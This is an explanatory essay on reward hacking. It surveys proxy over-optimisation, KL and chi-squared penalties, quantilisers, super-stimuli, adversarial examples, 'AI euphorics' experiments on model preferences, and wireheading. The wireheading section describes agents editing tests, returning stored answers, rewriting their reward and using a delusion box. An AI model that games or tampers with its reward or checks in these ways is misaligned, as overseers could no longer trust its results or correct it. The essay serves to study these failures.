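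Given this result, a developer should increase K, the limit on distance, in line with log(pM). If K grows more slowly, the policy doesn't use everything in the data, and if it grows faster, the developer risks over-optimisation without raising the ceiling. More data raises the ceiling slowly, by only about 40 per cent when the number of comparisons goes from a thousand to a million.

In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, the proposed rule, a curve in √(log M), explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score. A curve in √M explained 80 per cent and a straight line 57 per cent, but a curve in log M explained 99.0 per cent, so this test barely distinguishes it from the proposed rule. The fits were a little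 looser when the labels contained realistic noise, at about 95 to 96 per cent.

The theorem proves a ceiling but does not predict the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. In the construction that comes close to the ceiling, the proxy scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the data, so an answer on which the data give no information gets the average score. Optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the average gold reward, and the gain levels off. The fall therefore requires a proxy that scores some answers too high, which is a real danger where it has little data. A constraint on distance keeps the policy away from many of those answers, which supports premise 2. It also suggests another remedy, which is to use a proxy that gives unfamiliar answers no more credit than the data justify.

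### Penalties on distance

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting policy, adding a penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, whatever the penalty's strength. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. They also warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods, because a well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while barely increasing the divergence.

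Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty offers no protection of its own if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model. Some policies then reach any average reward, however high, while staying as close to the reference model as anyone could ask. Suppose, for example, that the reference model writes a report with a reward above t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1:

- A new policy that writes a report scoring above 1,000 once in a hundred times, instead of once in a million, gains at least about 10 points on average. It moves only 0.08 nats.
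- A policy that writes a report scoring above a million once in 100,000 times, instead of once in a trillion, also gains at least about 10 points. It moves only 0.00015 nats.

If the rewards followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, raising the average reward by 10 points would require a KL divergence of 50 nats. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the change in probability, so it stays small when a very rare output becomes thousands of times more common but remains rare. If true quality is light-tailed, it barely improves under such a policy, because the policy has hardly changed.

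The favourable result for independent, light-tailed error also holds for training with a KL penalty. If quality is light-tailed too and has no upper limit, it can rise without limit as the penalty is weakened. Heavy-tailed error can let a policy earn a high reward without improving quality, but bounding the reward prevents this. Even when the reward is unbounded, training may not find such a policy, since many other kinds of policy also earn a high reward.

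Kwa and colleagues' search for high-scoring strings shows that one real reward model was far from this danger. If a language model used the best string from that search 1 per cent of the time, it would diverge from the original model by about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Best-of-n selection would need more than a million candidates to diverge that far. This is good news about that reward model, but it also means that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does, because real errors are probably not independent of quality.

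### Stopping early

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why true reward can rise and then fall. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later occasions counting for less. These frequencies, called the *occupancy measure*, are the coordinates of a point in space, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat sides. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction.

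The proxy and the true reward are then two directions with an angle between them. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, a policy that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction at first gains true reward as well. Eventually it reaches a side and can raise the proxy further only by moving along that side, which may reduce the true reward. In the same way, the report-writer can add polish freely until it has used all 100 hours, and after that only by cutting back on checking.

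Each time the path turns, the policy gains less proxy reward per unit of distance, and a developer can measure this slowdown as a warning sign. If the developer knows that the angle between the proxy and true rewards is at most θ, they stop training when the rate of gain falls below sin θ times the rate in the proxy's own direction. If θ is 30 degrees, the threshold is half that rate. Up to that point, no true reward within the angle θ of the proxy can have fallen.

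Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That doesn't fit the claim by Wang and colleagues that reward hacking is the "inevitable consequence" of compressing a complex goal into a simple score and optimising that score, although random rewards in small worlds may be a poor guide to language models.

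The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It lost this much because it stops optimisation when going further could harm any true reward within the angle, even though going further would typically harm only one and improve most of the others. The rule also depends on the developer's estimate of θ. If the real angle is larger, the system may over-optimise as badly as it would without the rule.

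### Proxies that correlate with the goal

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on how designers choose proxies in practice. A designer imagines typical behaviour and picks a measure that tracks the goal there. In a traffic simulator, for instance, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times as long as people drive normally. The paper calls a proxy *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation of r with the true reward across the situations a base policy encounters and the actions it takes. Reward hacking occurs if optimising such a proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy earned.

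This definition allows the proxy and the goal to differ by any amount in situations that the base policy rarely reaches, so strong agreement on average doesn't rule out disaster there. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves, in a related setting, that any misspecification, however small, allows a catastrophic proxy. The proof uses an artificial construction, though, and the paper predicts that most natural proxies that satisfy a strong condition will do well.

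Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty can guarantee an improvement in true reward. They use the chi-squared divergence, written χ², which adds up (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x) over all outputs. If we measure each reward in standard deviations under the base policy, the guarantee is

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r

We can split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The χ² term is the most that moving away from the base policy could add to the remainder. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that the strength of the penalty therefore depends on the correlation r, and a weakly correlated proxy needs a stronger penalty.

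The three reports from the first section show how this works. Reward and acceptability had a correlation of 0.88 before training.

| Penalty β used in training | KL divergence | χ² divergence | Guaranteed change in acceptability | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | at least +0.06 | +0.08 |
| 0.005 | 2.3 | 23 | no worse than −0.20 | −0.19 |

The bound guarantees an improvement for the mildly trained policy but not for the strongly trained one, where acceptability fell. The χ² divergence also rises more sharply than the KL divergence when a rare output becomes common. It is about 100 in both heavy-tailed cases above, although the KL divergence is nearly zero in the second.

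Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the occupancy measure instead of the probabilities of single actions, because a slight change in an agent's actions can lead to very different situations. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in RLHF, this gave higher true reward than the usual penalty on actions. The designer still has to estimate r, which requires some way to judge the true reward of the base policy's behaviour. That is easier than judging every possible output, but a designer who overestimates r will set the penalty too low. The bound is also uninformative about policies far from the base policy, where the largest improvements might lie.

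### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposed limiting the optimiser's choice directly. A *quantiliser* takes a base distribution of actions, such as the reports that a trusted system would write, and ranks them by the proxy. It then picks at random from the top fraction q (the top 1 per cent if q = 0.01) instead of taking the best.

A quantiliser multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. So if the harm from an action is never negative, the average harm is at most 1/q times what it was under the base distribution, even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is. The limit on probabilities also closes the heavy-tailed loophole in the KL penalty, which relies on making very rare outputs thousands of times more likely.

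With the three reports, the top half of the probability before training is the third report (2 per cent) and most of the first (48 per cent). A quantiliser with q = 0.5 therefore writes the bad third report 4 per cent of the time, and average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.88, which is better than any result the KL penalty gives with these reports. But with q = 0.02, the top fraction contains only the third report, so the quantiliser writes it every time. The bound still holds, but it is now 100 per cent (2 per cent multiplied by 50), so it gives no protection.

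A designer who doesn't know how common bad outputs are under the base distribution can't tell which values of q are safe. Long tasks make this harder. If a system quantilises each of three successive decisions with q = 0.1, the upper bound on expected harm for the whole sequence is 1,000 times the base level instead of 10 times. A larger q is safer but gives up more of the improvement from optimisation, so a developer who wants better results has a reason to keep lowering it.

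## Super-stimuli: inputs that excite a detector more than the real thing

A quantiliser keeps to actions that a trusted system might have taken, so it seldom reaches cases where its proxy is badly wrong. For most of their history, animals had a similar protection by accident. A herring gull responds to the signs of an egg or of a parent's bill, and nothing in its surroundings showed those signs more strongly than real eggs and bills. Biologists learned what happens without that protection by making stronger signs themselves.

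### Gulls, eggs and beer bottles

Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's yellow bill, and the parent then regurgitates food. In the 1940s the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his students tested which features of the parent set off the pecking. They held models of a gull's head in front of newly hatched chicks, varied one feature at a time and counted the pecks. The colour and shape of the head hardly mattered. Chicks pecked more at a long, thin bill, at red, and at a strong contrast between the spot and its background. Tinbergen then combined these features in a thin red rod with three white bands. The chicks pecked at the rod more than at an accurate three-dimensional model of a gull's head.

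Textbook accounts leave out complications in the original experiments. In 2009 the biologist Carel ten Cate reviewed the original publications and pointed out that, in the first tests of spot colour, the chicks had pecked more at a black spot than at a red one. Tinbergen blamed the design. The red-spotted model was the standard for comparison, so chicks saw it more often than the others and may have stopped responding to it. He corrected the figures using a short follow-up experiment, but his later accounts did not mention the correction. Ten Cate and his colleagues repeated the work with a balanced design, and the chicks did peck most at red. Tinbergen's guess about the natural spot was therefore right, but the replication tested colours, not the rod. The comparison that made the rod famous also used a model head rather than a live parent, which moves and calls.

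The evidence from eggs is better. Tinbergen described an oystercatcher that tried to sit on a giant dummy egg and ignored its own. Gerard Baerends and his colleagues later tested such preferences by placing two dummy eggs on the rim of a herring gull's nest and recording which one the gull rolled in first. Each gull tends to favour one side of the nest, so they could measure how much larger the egg on the other side had to be before the gull chose it first. The gulls preferred eggs larger than their own, and also greener and more speckled ones. A gull might still choose a dummy with the wrong colour if it was big enough, as if the gull added up points for each feature.

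In *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described males of an Australian beetle, *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The female beetle is large, brown and shiny with a dimpled back, and the bottles were also brown and shiny, with rows of small glass bumps near the base. When Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on open ground, two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour. The males didn't leave until somebody pulled them off, and ants were attacking one of them as it tried to mate. The note shows that the bottles fooled the beetles, but Gwynne and Rentz did not offer the males a bottle and a female side by side, so the claim that a bottle is more attractive than any female is an inference from how long the males stayed.

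The brewery attracted beetles by accident, but some super-stimuli are the product of optimisation. A single cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest makes begging calls that sound like a whole brood, and its foster parents bring food to match. Natural selection on cuckoos produced these calls, and selection on warblers can favour resistance to them. Holen and colleagues modelled this contest in 2001 and found that the parasite's signal has to stay below some threshold of exaggeration. Above it, the host does better to treat the exaggeration as a sign of a parasite.

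### Why the strongest response lies beyond the good examples

Experiments on learning provide part of the explanation. In 1959 the psychologist Harley Hanson trained pigeons to peck a key when it glowed with light of 550 nanometres, a yellowish green. Some of the pigeons also learned not to peck at 555 nanometres, which is slightly yellower. He then tested the pigeons on a range of colours. Those trained only on 550 pecked most at about that wavelength, while those that had also learned not to peck at 555 pecked most at about 540, a colour they had never been rewarded for pecking. Psychologists use the term *peak shift* for this effect, in which an animal that has learned to tell a rewarded stimulus from an unrewarded one responds most strongly to a stimulus beyond the rewarded one, further from the unrewarded one.

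An older theory by Kenneth Spence explains the direction of the shift. Reward at 550 produces a tendency to peck, and lack of reward at 555 produces a tendency to hold back. Each tendency weakens with distance from the value that produced it. The first minus the second is greatest below 550, where the tendency to peck is still fairly strong and the tendency to hold back is weaker.

A perfectly rational detector can show the effect in a more extreme form. Suppose good reports cite 10 sources on average and bad ones cite 4, both kinds are equally common, and the number of sources within each kind is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a report with x sources is good are e^(2(x − 7)/3) to 1.

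| Sources cited | Odds that the report is good |
|---|---|
| 7 | 1 to 1 |
| 10 (the average good report) | about 7 to 1 |
| 20 | about 5,800 to 1 |
| 30 | about 4.6 million to 1 |

No detector could do better on the reports this one was built for. But it gives the highest odds to reports unlike either kind, such as those citing 30 sources, which almost no good report does. The detector only compares "good" with "bad", so it doesn't account for other possibilities, such as the report being a fabrication. Reward models are trained much like Hanson's pigeons, since they learn from pairs of answers in which people marked the better one.

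The biologist John Staddon made a related argument about evolution in 1975. A gull that sat on pebbles would lose its chicks, so selection acts against responding to things that are too small. Giant eggs don't exist, so selection never acts against responding to things that are too large, and the preference can keep increasing with size without harming the gull.

Peak shift explains only a preference for modest exaggeration of a learned feature, since the pigeons' pecking fell off again a little way past 540 nm. It doesn't explain why an image that looks like static can excite a network more than any photograph. Finding such an image takes a search through a very large space of possible images, most of which the detector's training didn't cover.

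### A test with two parts

An input is a super-stimulus if it produces a strong response but does not supply the thing wanted in proportion to that response. The second condition is needed because a strong response is not a fault in itself. A mathematician may be more excited by a new proof than by anything she has read before, and she is right to be if the proof is that good.

| Input | Is the response stronger than to any natural example? | Does it supply the thing in proportion? | Verdict |
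|---|---|---|---|
| Very ripe fruit | No, it is a natural example | Yes, it has the sugar that its taste promises | Well-founded preference |
| Calorie-free sweetener in a drink | Probably not | No, it has almost no energy | A decoy |
| Ice cream | Possibly | Energy yes, a balanced diet no | Depends on what the detector is for |
| Noise image optimised for a network | Yes, if the search worked | No | Super-stimulus |

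A diet drink tastes sweet without containing sugar, but it doesn't excite the sense of taste more than natural foods can. It is about as sweet as an ordinary soft drink, which is roughly one-tenth sugar, while honey is about four-fifths sugar. This is surprising, because people often give artificial sweetener as a typical super-stimulus. Hardly any wild food combines as much sugar and fat as ice cream, but ice cream does contain the energy that its taste signals. Whether it counts as a super-stimulus depends on what natural selection can be said to have intended.

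### How good is the evidence for junk food?

The Alignment Forum's reference page *Superstimuli* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a candy bar, which has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything in the environment where human tastes evolved. The psychologist Deirdre Barrett has extended the idea to television and pornography. The explanation is plausible, but it contains two claims: that people consume too much of these things, and that they do so because these things excite a detector beyond its natural range.

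There is good evidence for the first claim in the case of food. Kevin Hall and colleagues (2019) had 20 adults live in a research clinic for four weeks and eat ultra-processed food for two of them and unprocessed food for the other two. The meals on offer matched in calories, sugar, fat and fibre, and people could eat as much as they liked. They ate about 500 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained weight. But they rated the two diets as equally pleasant, which counts against the idea that they overate because the food tasted better than natural food can. They also ate the processed meals faster, which may explain some of the difference.

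A 2018 experiment by DiFeliceantonio and colleagues comes closer to supporting the second claim. People bid more money for snacks that combined fat with carbohydrate than for snacks with the same calories from only one of the two, and brain scans showed a stronger response to the combination in reward-related areas. This looks like a detector adding up features, as in Baerends's gulls. But the experiment compared only modern snacks, and nobody has established how strongly people respond to the best food in the wild.

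The evidence for most of the other human examples is weaker. Costa and Corazza (2006) found that the eyes and lips in 776 artistic portraits were larger and rounder than those in photographs of people of the same age and sex. Art students also exaggerated these features more when they drew themselves from memory than when they used a mirror. People therefore produce exaggerated signs of attractiveness, but the study does not establish whether they respond more strongly to the portraits than to any real face. The idea that junk food is a super-stimulus is a reasonable hypothesis about a real problem, but there is much less evidence for it than for the gulls' preference for large eggs.

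### Adversarial examples

Anyone with access to a neural network's internal workings can search for super-stimuli directly, using tools from research on *adversarial examples*. These are inputs deliberately altered to make a network give a wrong answer, usually by changes too small for a person to notice. In the best-known case, from a 2014 paper, a network classified a photograph as a panda with 58 per cent confidence, then as a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence after Ian Goodfellow and colleagues added a faint pattern to the pixels.

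A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If every number changes by 0.01 in whichever direction increases the total, the total rises by 0.01 × 0.01 × 196,608, or about 20. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.04. The directed change has over 400 times the effect, although the two altered images look equally close to the original.

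Adversarial examples and super-stimuli overlap. An adversarial example is an input designed to cause an error, even a marginal one, such as a picture that the network just barely classifies as a gibbon. A super-stimulus has to produce an exceptionally strong response, but it needn't resemble anything else or be designed by anyone. The beer bottle may be a super-stimulus but is not an adversarial example, because nobody designed it to cause an error. The panda picture that the network classified as a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence may be both.

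### Searching for the strongest response

*Activation maximisation* is the standard way to find out what a unit in a network responds to most. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced it in 2009. It starts from noise and repeats one step:

new image = old image + small step × gradient of the unit's response

The gradient is the direction in which changing the pixels raises the response fastest. After a few hundred or thousand steps, the response is often far higher than photographs produce.

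Nobody can compute gradients through a living brain. XDream, which Will Xiao and Gabriel Kreiman described in 2020, gets round this with an image generator that turns a list of numbers into a picture. The program shows a batch of pictures, records how strongly the unit or neuron responds to each, and then mixes and mutates the lists behind the most successful ones to make the next batch. Xiao and Kreiman tested it on artificial networks, where they could check the results against a measure that they called *relative activation*:

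relative activation = best response to a generated image ÷ best response to any of more than a million photographs

A value above 1 means that the generated image produced a stronger response than every photograph in the collection. XDream often achieved this, in different layers and in networks of different designs. A million photographs don't include every natural image, but this is about as close as anyone has come to testing whether a response is stronger than to any natural example. Carlos Ponce and colleagues had used the same approach on monkeys in 2019, producing images that excited neurons in the visual cortex more than the natural pictures in their comparison set did.

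TRIBE v2 is a network that predicts the activity a brain scanner would record while a person watches a video. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used activation maximisation to find still images for which the network predicted high activity in one brain region and low activity elsewhere. One target region was the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects.

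| Image | Predicted response of the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | +0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | +0.080 |
| Optimised image | +0.339 |

The optimised image contains things like eyes, a nose and a jaw, and its predicted response is about four times that of the photograph. The table shows that a network trained only to predict brain activity has super-stimuli of its own. These may or may not be super-stimuli for the brain, since nobody has shown the image to a person in a scanner. The comparison also used only one photograph, so it can't establish that the image beats every natural face.

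When Bladon and Bent let the optimiser use colour, it had three times as many numbers to adjust. The predicted response hardly changed (0.343 instead of 0.339), but the image acquired a tint and a fine texture that had nothing to do with faces. They kept to greyscale because it gave the optimiser fewer ways to raise the predicted response without making the image more like a face. Even in greyscale, the image with the highest score wasn't the one that looked most like a face.

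Small changes to an image can also disturb real neurons. Chong Guo and colleagues (2022) worked out small changes that should shift the responses of neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys, then showed the monkeys the altered images. The neurons were about as easy to disturb as the units of artificial networks trained to resist adversarial examples. This counts against the hope that a network built more like a brain would be safe from such inputs. But the monkeys weren't necessarily fooled, because a monkey's judgement of what it sees draws on very many neurons.

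### "AI drugs"

All these searches target a response to one kind of thing, such as faces. In 2026, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, targeted a model's preferences in general. Their paper, *AI Wellbeing*, covers what they call *functional wellbeing*, meaning behaviour as if some experiences were good for a model and others bad. They say that today's models are not necessarily conscious.

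The basic measurement is a forced choice. As Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes it, the researchers put transcripts of two conversations into a model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier or less sad. They did this with 56 models. They then gave every option a mean μ and a standard deviation σ that best reproduced the choices. In a model of this type, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the probability of choosing A over B is

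Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both standard deviations are 0.7 and the means differ by 1, for example, the model picks the better option about 84 per cent of the time. The researchers also located a zero point between good and bad experiences. On this scale a user who shares good news scored +2.30 with one leading model, debugging code scored +0.70, and an attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules scored −1.63, lower than a conversation with a user in crisis.

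The researchers then searched for inputs that would win as many of these comparisons as possible and called them *euphorics*. They used two main methods, which the Center for AI Safety describes briefly:

- For text, they trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write descriptions that another model would choose. The result for one model was a list of comforts: sunlight through leaves, children's laughter, fresh bread, a loved one's hand.
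- For images, they adjusted the pixels of a 256-by-256 picture directly by gradient descent. To people the finished pictures look like coloured static. The models described them as kittens, baby pandas, a smiling woman with a laughing baby, or a Buddha in a garden.

*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a summary of the study, tracks one image's score over 500 steps. The image started as noise with a score of about −2, overtook the best natural image at around step 75, and levelled off near +4.5. When a model ranked 30 images together with 644 text descriptions, it placed the euphoric images above 97 to 100 per cent of the descriptions, including the end of world hunger and a cure for cancer. The text euphorics had similar results. In contrived comparisons, models chose the list of comforts over saving a human life.

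The search used only the models' choices, but other measures changed too. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*, the models' ratings of their own happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and their open-ended answers became more cheerful. Across a fixed set of conversations, the share that did not count as clearly negative rose from 79.3 to 96.3 per cent. Scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding hardly changed, so the images had not simply impaired the models. Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, adds that models shown a euphoric image were less likely to end a conversation when given the option. Running the same search in reverse produced *dysphorics*. One model that had seen such an image summed up the future in one word, "grim". The researchers advise against making more dysphorics.

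The addiction-like results come from an experiment that resembles a row of slot machines. A model saw four options that looked alike. One led to a euphoric image, one to a well-liked natural image, one to a disliked natural image and one to a dysphoric image. The model had to try each option once and could then choose freely, over 100 rounds in all. A model that chose at random would pick the euphoric option 25 per cent of the time. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* gives these figures for three models that can process images:

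| Model | Share of choices that went to the euphoric option |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL 32B | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 82% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 78% |

In another experiment the researchers offered euphoric images as a reward for complying with unsafe requests, and dysphoric images as a threat. Compliance was highest with the reward and lowest with the threat, but the differences were usually below 5 percentage points and seldom above 10.

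### Preference, perception and feeling

These results are good evidence about preferences in the behavioural sense. The models had to learn by trial and error which option led to which images, so their choices don't just reflect how they answer one kind of question. But the slot-machine result doesn't justify the much stronger word "addiction". Anyone who likes one of four options best will keep choosing it once they know where it is, and a perfectly consistent chooser would have picked it well over 82 per cent of the time. Addicted people and animals keep going back to something even when doing so loses them something they value, or when they no longer enjoy it. In the unsafe-request experiment, the models in a sense had to give something up to get the images, and the effect was small.

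It's also unclear which detector the images excite. The models report seeing kittens and babies, so perhaps the static acts on the part of the network that recognises things, and the models prefer the image because they ordinarily like kittens. The image would then be a super-stimulus for vision, and the preference itself would be normal. This would also explain why the other measures moved together. The Center for AI Safety takes that as a sign that they all reflect one underlying property, but a model that believed it was looking at a heap of kittens might well choose the picture, report a better mood and write more cheerfully. However, a natural picture of kittens ought to please most models, while *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* notes that a euphoric image made for one model has little or no effect on another. Whatever makes these images more appealing than real photographs is therefore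 specific to the network on which the search ran.

The text euphorics are harder to explain as mistaken perception, because a person can read them and finds in them just what the model does. They are odd because the model ranks a pleasant afternoon above curing cancer. The Center for AI Safety itself concludes that "blindly maximizing AI preferences" is unlikely to give people outcomes that they want. To meet the second half of the test, the afternoon must fail to supply something that the preference exists to find. It clearly does fail if developers meant the model's preferences to track what is good for people. If the preferences don't stand for anything beyond themselves, that half of the test doesn't apply, and a euphoric is just something the model likes very much.

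These results don't settle whether the models feel anything. Williams argues that the study's data fit several explanations besides states that are pleasant or unpleasant to be in. The model might have preferences without any pleasure, make judgements about what is valuable, hold false beliefs about its own moods, or play a character who has moods. Across 42 models, the average correlation between the choices and the self-ratings was 0.47, so the two could well be measuring different things. Models might also end unpleasant conversations because they have learned which topics are inappropriate, which would also explain why they call those conversations sad. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who works on the moral status of AI, told Gioino that it remains unclear whether such systems express feelings of their own or represent what a helpful assistant would feel.

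The slot-machine experiment tests whether models seek out more of a good experience, at least for images, so Williams's complaint that the researchers looked only at actions that end bad experiences seems too strong. The experiment also partly meets a standard proposed in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), that several measures should agree and that the supposed state should predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it. A model could meet that standard without feeling anything, since the standard covers only functional states.

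But Williams has another objection, which the slot machines don't address. People respond to a feeling in two ways. They change its cause, as when they take a hand off a hot pan, or they change the feeling itself, as when they take a painkiller and leave the injury untreated. None of the experiments he reviews tested for the second kind of response. A model that keeps choosing the euphoric option may be choosing it for the pictures of kittens or for the state those pictures put it in, and its choices would look the same either way.

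## Wireheading: taking control of the reward signal

A euphoric image affects a model's choices through its vision. In 1953, at McGill University, James Olds and Peter Milner found that they could reward a rat without using its senses.

### The rats and the lever

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered brain-stimulation reward by accident. Olds put a rat with an electrode in its brain in an open enclosure and pressed a hand-held button to give it quarter-second pulses of current. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Olds (2024), he noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last shock.

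The next step, which Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, was to put the rats in a box with a lever that let them switch on the current themselves. The rats got nothing for pressing it except the pulse (NeuWrite West, *Olds & Milner, 1954*). According to SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, four rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, responded 75 to 92 per cent of the time with the current on and 6 to 21 per cent with it off.

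Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, made hungry rats run a maze to reach a lever that stimulated their brains, because a rat shut in a small box with the lever might press it out of mere compulsion. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth. They had received no current yet that day on any of those runs, so they were running towards a reward they remembered. Other rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, and took more painful shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would take for a meal.

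Whether the rats forgot to eat and sleep, as AI papers often say they did, depended on the electrode's position. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again. Another, with an electrode further forward, pressed 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session, but only 1,000 times in total when it had the lever for 24 hours. The evidence on starvation came later, in 1965, when Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats a short daily session in which they could press for food or for stimulation. Some of the rats chose stimulation to the point of starvation.

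Writers often cite two human cases alongside the rat experiments. In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath let a patient known as B-19 stimulate his own brain. The patient reported pleasure, alertness and warmth, and protested when anybody took the device away. In a case published in 1986, a woman with an electrode to treat chronic pain spent whole days stimulating herself with it. She neglected her family and her hygiene, and adjusted the current so often that she developed an open sore on her finger.

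These cases show that self-stimulation can take over a person's life, but two patients are too few to show how often that would happen. The cases also don't show that the patients felt intense pleasure. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued that such electrodes may make people want more stimulation without making them enjoy it much.

The rats and the patients learned what the switch did by using it, but somebody else had implanted the electrode and connected the switch. The worry about AI is that a system might find or build that connection on its own.

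### Tampering with the function and tampering with its input

A reward process has a function that turns information into a number, and it has the information itself. Everitt and colleagues divide tampering accordingly:

- *Reward-function tampering* changes the function, its output or the feedback that trains it. In one of their examples, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer writes an update of its own, which always gives the maximum reward.
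- *Input tampering* leaves the function alone and corrupts the information it receives. A self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

Both definitions refer to the designers' expectations. Designers assume certain conditions, such as that nobody will rewrite the code. An agent tampers with the reward function if it affects the function by breaking one of these conditions. Designers also expect the link between the world and the function's input to vary within some range, since a robot's view changes whenever it turns its head. An agent tampers with the input if it pushes that link outside the range.

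Everitt and colleagues also call input tampering gaming, because the reward function still works as written. It is clearer to keep "gaming" for cases like padding a report, where the reward function and its input both work as the designers intended. Some cases are still hard to classify.

| Case | What changes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A cleaning robot, rewarded when it sees no mess, covers its camera | The link between the room and the image | Input tampering |
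| The same robot turns to a clean wall and stays there | Only its position, and the designers expected it to turn | Gaming |
| A person takes a drug for pleasure | The brain's response to an unchanged situation | Function tampering |
| A coding system edits the test that sets its reward | The rule that gives the reward | Function tampering |
| The system leaves the test alone and writes code that recognises the test's questions and returns stored answers | Nothing in the measuring process | Gaming |
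| The report-writer persuades the reviewer, with good reasons, that a surprising claim is true | The reviewer's opinion, in the way the company wants | Neither |
| The report-writer persuades the reviewer to stop checking sources | The standard for all later reports | Function tampering |

The robot that covers its camera and the robot that stares at a wall get the same reward and leave the room equally dirty. They fall under different headings only because the designers expected one kind of movement and not the other. The kind of action doesn't determine which heading applies either. Some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run any code by making the right sequence of moves, so an agent could rewrite its score just by playing.

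The drug is an awkward case because nobody designed the brain's reward system, so calling its use "tampering" treats natural selection as a designer with intentions. A patient who takes morphine after an operation also changes that system, and people generally approve.

The distinction between gaming and input tampering nearly disappears when overseers see only a system's written output. A camera shows whatever is in front of it, and Everitt and colleagues count holding up a picture before the lens as input tampering. But a reviewer with only a report to read sees just what its writer wrote. Citing a made-up source might be equivalent to holding up the picture, or it might be one more way the text misleads. Function tampering is easier to distinguish, because opening the ratings file is a different act from writing a report.

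### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would tamper with their input if they could do so perfectly. They imagined a *delusion box* between an agent and its surroundings. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box. The box runs that program on whatever the surroundings send back, and the agent observes only the result.

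They considered four ideal agents, which plan better than any real computer could. The agents differ in what they maximise and how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward number it receives | Yes, it sets the number to 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeker | Observing, as soon as possible, that it has reached its goal | Yes, the box can show success before work could bring it about |
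| Prediction-seeker | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Yes, it makes the box produce a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeker | What it learns about its environment | Not consistently, because the box would block what it could still learn |

The argument for the reinforcement learner compares the expected rewards of using the box and of honest work. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward per step for honest work in a world that has the box. Using the box has an expected reward of at least P × 1 per step. Honest work has an expected reward of at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, generously assuming that it earns the full reward in a world without the box. The box is therefore the better choice once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds.

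The goal-seeker should use the box at a much lower P. In Ring and Orseau's model, each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. If honest work takes 10 steps and the box can display success in 3, the agent should use the box once P is above 2³⁻¹⁰, which is less than 1 per cent. This threshold falls further as the honest work takes longer.

Bill Hibbard notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that these arguments are written formally but aren't complete proofs. They also assume that the agent has explored enough to believe in the box. Still, the main point doesn't depend on the details. The three agents that use the box can all meet their aims by observing the right things, so a device that controls their observations can satisfy those aims without any change in the world.

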